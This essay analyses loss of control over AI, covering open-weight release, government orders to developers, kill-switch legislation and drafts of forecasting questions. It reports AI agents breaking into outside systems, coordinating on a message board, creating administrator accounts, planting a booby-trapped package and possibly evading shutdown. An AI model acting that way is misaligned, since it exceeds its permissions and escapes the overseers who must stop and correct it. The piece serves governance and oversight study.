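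Airbnb can switch off its copies of Qwen, but Alibaba has no obvious means of doing so. The committees warn instead that American businesses are becoming dependent on Chinese models, and that a model's behavior may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. A developer that can't send new commands to a copy may still have influenced its behavior through training. An operator can stop a copy, but replacing it may be slow. DoorDash estimated that this could take six months for one model embedded in a larger system.

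### The dispute over open release

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organizations have signed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the surprise release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, prompted the letter. OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not.

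On one view, when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, everyone loses control over a class of systems. The leading developers could together have switched off all their models before publication, but afterwards neither they nor any government can, and each release adds another model that nobody can withdraw. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which supports open release when it is safe, says that a model that can't be released safely "must not be released at all".

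On the other view, open release spreads control among many people instead of leaving it with a few companies. The letter says open weights let organizations keep their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. It warns against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also lists the diffusion of power among the benefits of openness.

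The first view is about whether any person or group can stop all the copies, and the second is about whether each user can control their own. Both can be true, and the letter supports both. It states that open weights give customers greater control and that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". In a statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei also says that open weights give customers more control and that nobody can withdraw them. He opposes a ban on open-weight models.

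What they still disagree about is mostly what happens when many people control capable models.

**Attack and defense.** The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to give attackers the advantage. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defense would take years. The letter's argument is mostly about cybersecurity, so each side could be right about its own example.

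Releasing one more open-weight model may add little danger if an equally good one is already available. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Just Security published an argument that ending American open releases would lead the world to use Chinese models instead. These are good objections to restrictions in a single country, but they are weaker as a defense of open release in general because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

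It is also unclear whether open release makes AI systems more likely to escape their operators. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, which publishes open models and so has a commercial interest in the question. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than usual because developers can't see what happens to downloaded copies and could easily miss an incident.

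The letter says closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face attack supports this. But once the company knew, it could stop the test runs and withdraw the research model. If thousands of organizations had been running that model, each would have had to notice the problem and act on it separately.

Companies that sell access to closed models gain from restrictions on open ones, as their critics point out, while many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that run on open models. These commercial interests don't show which side is right. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Such tests could resolve part of the disagreement about what a model can do, and they matter more for open models, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability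 after publication can't withdraw the copies.

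## Governments' control over AI developers and over AI systems

Mandatory safety tests like those Amodei proposes work only if developers obey the government that requires the tests. People who say that governments are losing control of AI may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that developers no longer obey, that a government can't control the AI systems it uses itself, or that it can't stop a system run from another country.

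| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A government can't make developers obey. | A company defies a binding order and carries on, or moves abroad to escape one. | Companies promptly carry out orders that they object to. |
| A government can't control the systems it uses itself. | An army or ministry tries to correct or stop a system and fails, or can't do its work once the system is off. | Staff switch the system off in surprise drills and manage without it. |
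| A government can't stop a system run from another country. | The host country refuses to act, and outside pressure doesn't stop the system. | The host country shuts the system down on request. |

A government usually can't shut down a company's AI itself, so if it can't make the company obey, it has little control over the AI. An order to stop a model works only if the company is both willing and able to carry it out. For example, if there is a 95% chance that the company would obey, and an 80% chance that it could then stop every copy, the order has a 76% chance of succeeding.

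### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and access returned on July 1.

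The dispute was about a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could give users a working cyberweapon. He said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws the jailbreak uncovered were minor ones that other public models could also find.

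If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a request but obeyed a legal order the same evening, while saying publicly that the order was a mistake. This is good evidence that the US government can make an American company withdraw a hosted model, even one with hundreds of millions of users. It also shows that Anthropic could cut off all its customers at once.

The order restricted who could use the models, however, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention any instruction to stop running them. The company kept the weights, and the directive, as Anthropic describes it, would have let American employees keep using both models. The government's control was also imprecise, since an order about foreigners ended up shutting out Americans.

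It isn't clear that the government had the legal power to do this. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on its general export regulations, which no administration had previously enforced to control access to an AI model. The regulations fit model weights best, but customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises similar doubts about treating access to the two models as an export. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling. Another company might sue, and if it won, the government would need a new law to do the same thing.

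The government was concerned that users could get around Anthropic's safeguards. Nobody claimed that either model had disobeyed the company, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a government could stop a model that its developer had already failed to stop. It also provides little evidence about open-weight models, since a letter to the developer would leave everyone else's copies running.

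### Voluntary testing or licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing AI models before release. Companies can let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The reviews focus on hacking abilities and other national security concerns. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and applies to "covered frontier models" without defining them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

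Some analysts think the government ended up with a licensing system anyway. Conner (2026) calls it "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, having set out the full argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Conner argues that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

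This convincingly describes how companies behave. If they all wait for approval because they fear a letter like Anthropic's, the effect is much the same as if the law required a license. But the arrangement might not survive a challenge. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. The strongest evidence about the government's power will come when a company releases a model despite the government's objection.

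The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Conner, outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, some of the control the US government gained would come from other governments. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could no longer test a model like Mythos 5 before release.

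Even a strict licensing system for releases might not cover what companies do internally. On July 8, the day of the Axios report, a group of agents that included some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol began using their new message board. These agents later attacked Hugging Face. The government was deciding when the public could have GPT-5.6 while OpenAI didn't know what some copies were doing. In June, Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS had urged the National Security Agency, when deciding which models the framework covers, to consider internal models that companies never intend to release.

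It is also harder to check whether a company has obeyed an order about internal use. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, anyone with an account could see that they were gone. If the government ordered a company to stop using a model for its own research, officials might need inspectors or access to the company's records to know whether it had stopped.

### Systems the government uses, and systems abroad

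The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides some evidence about the AI systems the government itself uses. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls by recalling that the Pentagon had already "kicked" Anthropic out of its building. Conner writes that OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic in a contract dispute.

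The Pentagon can apparently change suppliers, but that is different from being able to correct or stop a model in the middle of an operation. Changing suppliers may also become harder as more of the Pentagon's work depends on a particular model. A drill in which commanders lose an AI system without warning would provide better evidence than a contract dispute, though armies have good reasons to keep the results secret.

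A government's control over foreign AI systems depends more on where the computers running them are than on the developer's nationality. If an American firm runs a Chinese model on a server in Virginia, US authorities can in principle go to the firm or its hosting company. If the same model runs in Shanghai, US authorities need the Chinese government's help. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models had about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. This figure measures the models' popularity, not how many of them run outside the reach of US law.

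A government may be unable to control even the servers within its borders, because its own courts may limit its power to do so. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one possible chokepoint, since a country without enough of them will struggle to train or run many large models. But a ban on chip sales can't stop a model from running on chips someone already has. The Lawfare article also casts doubt on whether chip controls have even slowed China down, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions.

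### "Human control" after the Shenzhen talks

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi had already used the phrase at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi talked about superintelligence but didn't discuss what the word means. Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

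AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC the next day. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI, or advanced AI, should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

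According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Neither side said which humans must have control. A stolen model that obeys the thieves is under human control, and so are drones that obey a general overthrowing the government. Xi presumably had neither in mind, but both are consistent with AI that "always remains under human control".

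Bessent's version covers fewer systems but isn't much clearer. It requires humans to be involved in "any" military decision, but a colonel who tells a swarm of drones in the morning to fire at anything that moves is involved in every decision the swarm makes that day. An officer who approves 500 targets an hour is also involved, but can hardly have checked them. The ban on autonomy, however, applies only to "major" actions, so it is unclear whether an AI could carry out a minor strike by itself. Headlines that say humans will stay "in control" or "in charge" describe something stronger than involvement.

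A commitment that the other side could verify would name the person who must decide, the systems covered, what that person must be able to do, and how the other country could check. For example:

*No AI system will be able to transmit an order to launch a nuclear weapon unless the head of state, or a deputy named in advance, has approved that particular launch. The transmitter will have a physical lock that only a human officer can open, and inspectors from the other country may watch a test of the lock once a year.*

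This covers far less than "any military decisions", but it would still be hard to agree on because neither army wants to show the other how it sends launch orders. Inspectors would also have to trust that no second transmitter exists. A physical lock is at least easier to inspect than software, which someone can change after the inspectors leave.

### Which humans are in charge

The term "human control" also hides conflicts between a government, the companies it regulates and the people it governs. Suppose a company has an internal model that trades on stock markets around the world. The company can change the model or shut it down at any time, but the government can't use its legal power to restrain the model because regulators don't know it exists.

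A government can also have too much control. Conner points out that under a secret framework, an administration could name one political party as a "trusted partner" and give it the newest models before an election, while denying them to the other party. It could also secretly require companies to change their models' outputs as a condition of release. In both hypothetical abuses, the models would work as the company and the administration intended, but voters, and perhaps Congress and the courts, could not object to an arrangement they didn't know about.

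In November 2026, AI leaders argued about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will do this and in many cases should. The story also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly defended keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

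Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

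The employees' reported view combines a prediction with a recommendation, and someone could accept one without the other. Anthropic's reply about training addresses neither directly. A model that never undermines oversight could still run a country if voters or officials asked it to, which would be closer to gradual disempowerment than to an escape.

Amodei's distinction between governing and driving is useful, but many cases fall in between. An AI that decides who gets a hospital bed is doing a task, and its thousands of decisions a day add up to a policy. Whether people can take the decision back from the AI may matter more than whether the AI is governing or driving. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights hasn't lost control of them if the council can vote to return to the old system and still has engineers who know how to run it.

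"Humans in charge" could also describe a single company's executives being in charge of everyone else. "Subject to democratic processes" is better because it implies that citizens and their representatives have control, but it doesn't specify which country's citizens should decide about a model used worldwide.

### Stopping a system that has escaped its developer

The July incidents prompted a proposal to give the US government a clearer power to order shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. After certain incidents, including a "loss-of-control scenario", the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act. The company could ask the department to reconsider but would have to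 comply in the meantime, and the department would have to verify its compliance.

A company that violated such an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That would quickly ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the bill covers. But a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay the penalty and keep a valuable model running. The government might therefore also need a court order to make it stop.

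The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend. Like SB 53, it leaves unclear how to treat cases in which the developer and the operator want different things. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in apparently wouldn't trigger the emergency power, even though the bill's sponsors cited it.

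A more basic limit is that the government's orders would go to the company. For example, if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, that would trigger the power, and the government would then tell the company to shut the system down. Such an order would help if the company had been too slow or reluctant to use stronger methods, such as cutting off electricity to its own data center, but not if the model were running on servers the company couldn't reach.

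In that case, a government would have to find the machines and deal with whoever owns them. If only a few hosting firms are involved, urgent phone calls and court orders might be enough. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by RAND in 2025, considers three options that would remain if an AI had spread around the world. A government could detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, shut down the global internet, or release specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective.

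The nuclear and internet options would also harm enormous numbers of people with no connection to the AI. In the Safety Report's terms, regaining control would be "extremely costly" if these methods worked and perhaps impossible if they didn't. No government could shut down the global internet alone, so many states would have to act together, and even then it might not be possible.

Governments have a much better chance of regaining control of an escaped AI system early on, while it is still on a few machines that somebody can identify. At an event on recent containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, called for mandatory incident reporting and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. An early response may also require quick help from a rival. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel for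 AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an agent escaped from an American company and turned up on servers in Shanghai, calling the Chinese government might stop it sooner than anything the US government could do alone.

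## Writing forecasting questions that name the controller and the systems

An order to stop an AI system can fail because the developer refuses to obey or because it can't. If a forecasting question covers only whether the system is still running, both cases get the same answer. People who write questions can prevent most mix-ups of this kind by settling nine things before anyone gives a probability:

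- Controller: whose control is at issue.
- Systems in scope: one copy, one model, one company's models or some larger class.
- Ability lost: directing the system, modifying it or stopping it.
- Minimum duration, and when the clock starts.
- Attempts to regain control: what the controller has to try before anyone can say that it failed.
- Exclusions, such as theft by people, deliberate release and staged tests.
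- Sources: whose account of the events is good enough.
- Deadline, both for the events and for the evidence.
- Who decides the answer.

A definition or a statute doesn't need a deadline, but it needs most of the other parts of a forecasting question. Each of the earlier cases left out at least one of them.

| Case | What it left unclear |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' control question | Whose inability, which systems, which ability and by when |
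| Manifold's question on $1 billion in losses | Whether anyone has to lose control at all |
| Questions on deaths from rogue AI | Who the operators are, and whether they could stop the system |
| Question on shutting down a power-seeking system | Whether "system" means a copy or a model, and whether the shutdown has to fail |
| International AI Safety Report | How long the loss lasts, and how much expense is "extremely costly" |
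| EU Code of Practice | Which humans, and whether one escaped copy is enough |
| SB 53's loss-of-control category | Whose control, and which ability |
| Headlines about OpenAI's agents | Which AI systems, and for how long |
| Claims that the industry has lost control | Whether one company or all of them, and whether at the same time |
| Warnings that nobody can recall open-weight models | Whether each operator can still stop its own copy |
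| Trump and Xi's "human control" | Which humans, which systems and how anyone would check |

### Five drafts

The five draft questions below share one set of rules so that their answers differ only because of the controller and the systems each question names.

- The events must happen on or after January 1, 2027, and before January 1, 2029, UTC.
- A copy is *out of bounds* if, without a person directing it to, it gets into a computer that neither its developer nor the computer's owner has allowed it to use. It is also out of bounds if it keeps running after its developer tries to stop it. It stays out of bounds until the developer stops it or its run ends.
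- Trying to stop a copy means ordering it to halt, ending its process, revoking its access, cutting its power or getting the owner of its hardware to do one of these. Opening an investigation isn't enough.
- The clock pauses while staff who could stop the copy know what it is doing and let it continue.
- Three things don't count: copies that people have stolen, copies whose weights the developer chose to publish (except in question 4), and tests in which the model gets into only those computers that the testers set aside for it.
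- The evidence must come from the developer, an affected organization, a government agency, a court or an investigator who has seen the logs. If no such evidence is public before January 1, 2030, the answer is no.
- A panel of five people decides by majority vote and publishes its reasons. None of them may work for a developer named in the questions or own shares in one.

The questions are:

1. Will a copy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra be out of bounds for at least 72 hours in a row?
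2. Will a copy of any model developed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI or OpenAI be out of bounds for at least 72 hours in a row?
3. Will all five of those developers have a copy of one of their models out of bounds for the same 72 hours?
4. Will copies of the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro keep running for at least 72 hours while their operator, and the owners of the computers they are known to be running on, are all trying to stop them?
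5. If a national government or the EU orders one of the five developers to stop running a model, will a copy still be running 72 hours after the order's deadline
   - (a) because the model has resisted or evaded the developer's attempts to stop it throughout those 72 hours?
   - (b) because the developer refused to stop it?

A fixed list of companies avoids arguments about who counts as a "leading" developer, but a company that is unknown today could be ahead of all five by 2028.

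The extra year allows time to find evidence, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its four break-ins. The rule on sources is needed because journalists, like everyone else, use "control" loosely. A photo caption in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents "escaped its control". A question that relied on such wording would resolve yes even if nobody had checked how many copies escaped or for how long.

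The rule that a question resolves as no when nobody reports the event solves a problem that Metaculus has run into. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million. A prominent report could have settled the question as yes, but nobody could show that no such loss had happened anywhere, so the question could realistically only resolve as yes or go unresolved. Forecasters who notice this have a reason to lean toward yes, so Metaculus voids such questions. Questions about loss of control have the same problem, because some losses of control may go unreported.

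### Checking a forecaster's answers

Some of the answers constrain each other. The answer to question 2 must be at least as high as the answers to questions 1, 3 and 5(a). This holds for question 1 because GPT-6 Astra is one of the models in question 2, and for question 3 because anything that happens to all five developers happens to at least one of them. It holds for 5(a) because a model that spends 72 hours defeating its developer's attempts to stop it is out of bounds throughout.

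P(2) ≥ P(1), P(2) ≥ P(3), P(2) ≥ P(5a)

Question 1 does not have to get a higher probability than question 3, because OpenAI could contribute to a yes on question 3 by losing control of another model while keeping control of GPT-6 Astra. It would have to if question 1 covered every OpenAI model.

The probabilities for questions 4 and 5(b) don't have to be higher or lower than those for any other question, because the operators in question 4 are mostly not developers, and a developer that defies an order in question 5(b) may have complete control of its model. The probability of a yes on at least one part of question 5 must be no lower than the higher of the two parts' probabilities and no higher than their sum.

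Suppose a forecaster gives these answers:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5(a) | 5(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4% | 15% | 2% | 20% | 18% | 3% |

The 18% and the 15% can't both be right. Perhaps the story of a model defying a government was so vivid that the forecaster forgot it was only one way for question 2 to resolve yes. The same mistake may explain the odd results of the AI Impacts surveys. The forecaster has to raise the 15% or lower the 18%, and the check doesn't show which. Passing the check doesn't make a forecast good either, since someone who answers 50% to every question would pass.

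### Running the drafts on 2026

A question writer can test the drafts by moving the window to 2026 and replacing GPT-6 Astra with the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A sensible version of question 1 should resolve yes, since OpenAI's agents were breaking into systems from July 8 until about July 20 without the company's staff realizing it.

Draft 1 doesn't clearly give that answer, because it requires a single copy to be out of bounds for 72 hours, and these agents worked in relays. According to METR, the agent that started the main message board handed its notes about ten hours later to a newer agent with a much larger remaining budget. A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, roughly 74 hours after the first post. Even if posting on the board counts as being out of bounds, an agent that stopped then could have reached 72 hours only if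 it had joined within two and a half hours of the first post. The answer for the most serious incident of the year would therefore depend on how long a few agents happened to run.

A better version is:

*Will copies of GPT-6 Astra, running together or one after another, be out of bounds for at least 72 hours, with no break longer than 24 hours? Later copies count only if they continue what earlier copies started.*

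The last sentence is necessary because a large developer runs so many copies that unrelated minor break-ins could otherwise add up to one long episode. Questions 2 and 3 need the same change. With it, the drafts give these answers for 2026:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first version | Unclear | It depends on how long individual agents ran. |
| 1, revised | Yes | Agents were out of bounds from July 8 and built on each other's work. |
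| 2, revised | Yes | One developer is enough. |
| 3, revised | No | There is no evidence that all five developers had copies out of bounds at once. |
| 4 | No | There is no known case. |
| 5(a) and 5(b) | No | The US order in June restricted who could use Anthropic's models, and the company complied within hours. |

The draft questions exclude only tests that stay on the testers' own machines, which does not rule out the July break-in. Excluding everything that happens during a test, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, would rule it out. Another rule pauses the clock from June 27, when OpenAI's responders decided to let the test run. The agents stayed active for another week, but that week doesn't count as lost control because OpenAI was letting them continue.

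The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 is harder to classify. The institute gave the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms, so a question about models "reaching the internet" would not cover the incident. The drafts would cover any break-in on a computer whose owner hadn't agreed to it, but they name the developer as the controller, and the institute was running this test. Forecasting failures by testers would require a separate question that names the tester as the controller.

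Question 5 also misses copies that the developer has lost track of. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model in the July 23 shutdown and didn't stop it until July 29. If a government had ordered a halt with a deadline of July 23, a copy would still have been running 72 hours later, but both parts of the question would resolve no because the model hadn't resisted and the company hadn't refused. A third part covering such copies would fix this.

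### One hour, 72 hours or 30 days

The same incidents give different answers if the minimum duration changes.

| Incident | One hour | 72 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, counting from July 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents, counting from the first attempt to stop them on July 19 | Unclear | No | No |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so they meet the shortest threshold but not the others. The result also depends on which duration the question measures. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5's booby-trapped package was online for about an hour, which is right at the one-hour threshold, but the model had been working toward the attack for much longer.

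In the second row of the table, the answer depends heavily on when the clock starts. OpenAI's agents were out of bounds for more than a week because nobody noticed them, not because attempts to stop them failed. OpenAI dates the alert to July 19 and says its responders removed the administrator accounts that agents had created in the first hours of July 20. Regaining control therefore took less than 72 hours after the alert, but these dates don't show whether it took more than one hour.

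Even the 30-day answer could change. OpenAI says agents first got unintended internet access on May 26, 32 days before its responders decided on June 27 to let the test run. If the agents of those weeks count as one continuous episode, the answer could be yes. However, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. If anyone on that team could have stopped the runs, the count of days would have paused almost from the start.

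The three durations suit different purposes. An hour is long enough to be significant if alarms work as companies intend. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. An agent that is out of bounds for an hour would have got past the alarm, the response or both. A 72-hour threshold captures failures that outlast a weekend, and a 30-day threshold captures those that are either very well hidden or very hard to fix. A forecaster can answer all three questions on one page in what Metaculus calls a question group, and the probabilities must not rise as the duration gets longer.

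### When the companies hold the evidence

Outsiders usually learn about these incidents only if a developer looks for them and publishes what it finds. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done without its help. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and Anthropic found no other cases as severe as the four.

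Public sources can only partly make up for this. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity about whether investigators could detect a loss of control from public information. They list 12 kinds of trace, including conversations that users post online, unexpected connections between servers, and company purchasing records. They think such monitoring is worth building now, but conclude that it cannot by itself detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most informative records.

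The most developed example is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it analyzed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. This is useful evidence about how models treat their users, but people can only share conversations they have seen, and the public was not watching OpenAI's agents in July.

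Question 4 has the weakest evidence. The interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on someone's own server can run without those providers, and Bollinger and colleagues say that outsiders can see less as systems move from the cloud to local machines. A "no" on question 4 would therefore be weak evidence that nothing happened.

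The best remedy is to let independent investigators see the companies' records. The Decoder describes METR's proposal for investigations that would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether copies colluded and what in the training caused the behavior. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Questions 1 to 3 need little more than a narrow investigation, since they depend mainly on which model was out of bounds and when that began and ended.

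Depending on a company's cooperation can affect what investigators publish. In a footnote to its report on the July break-in, METR says it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. Still, a company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes the results can cause a forecasting question to resolve yes and get bad headlines, while the question resolves no for a company that never looks.

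Forecasters can reduce this unfairness a little by adding a companion question: *Will all five developers let an outside investigator search their logs for copies that were out of bounds, and publish the result?* If the answer is no, readers will know that a "no" on question 2 means little. The panel could also record who discovered each incident, so that companies get some credit for finding their own. Neither step would outweigh the fear of a lawsuit, and a legal duty to report would help more than either.

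Prizes can also create bad incentives. Metaculus tells authors to avoid questions that would reward someone for an illegal or harmful act. An engineer with a large bet on question 1 could make money by loosening an agent's restrictions or hiding an incident. Unpaid forecasts, or small prizes for accuracy over many questions, are safer than a real-money market.

### Resolution councils and the LEAP wording error

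A resolution council, such as the panel of five in the drafts, is a group of people who agree in advance to judge how a question came out. Councils are useful when no official figure will exist, and they can judge what would have happened, such as whether a developer that never tried to stop a model could have stopped it.

*AI safety forecasting questions* relies on a council to resolve many of its questions, including some about spending and computing power on which governments and companies may not publish figures. It also marks some questions as possibly unresolvable, including how likely the first model trained with a given multiple of GPT-4's computation is to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. A council can interpret evidence but can't make up for evidence that nobody has, and the document says a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about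 the risk of a permanent AI takeover.

When a council decides the answer, forecasters are predicting the council's decision rather than the event itself. People easily confuse the two, as a report on the LEAP panel of AI experts shows. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The blogger titotal explains that the survey had instead asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the *probability that panelists would choose* "rapid".

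These three questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The forecaster also expects a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will do so by mistake if progress is slow. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

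The percentage of panelists who choose "rapid" is different again. Suppose the same forecaster expects 80% of them to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 34%. Hardly anyone would do that calculation during a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. So nobody can say which of the three questions the 23% is an answer to.

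The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so it can score the forecasts only if they are about votes, which anyone can count. It also said the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings. Both points are fair, and titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable. But readers wanted to know what experts expect from AI, and they can't learn that from a forecast of votes alone.

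With loss of control, the error would probably go in the other direction, because a panel will miss incidents that companies hide. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some developer's model will be out of bounds for 72 hours, a 60% chance that the panel will find out if it is, and a 1% chance that the panel will wrongly say yes if it isn't. The forecaster should then give about 13% as the answer to the question the panel resolves. A newspaper that reported this as a 13% chance of losing control would understate the forecaster's estimate by about a third.

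The remedy titotal recommends for LEAP works here too. Forecasters should first give their own probability of the event, and then the probability that the panel will say it happened. The second forecast can be scored, even though it may never be possible to score the first. The size of the gap between them shows how much a forecaster distrusts the evidence.

### When nobody is left to decide

If an AI system kills everyone, no panel will be left to resolve a question about extinction, so the question can only ever resolve no. This distorts incentives, as does Metaculus's opposite problem of questions that can't resolve no. A forecaster who cares only about their score should answer 0% on extinction, whatever they believe. The same may be true of milder outcomes, such as a takeover in which people survive but the AI systems control what the panel can publish.

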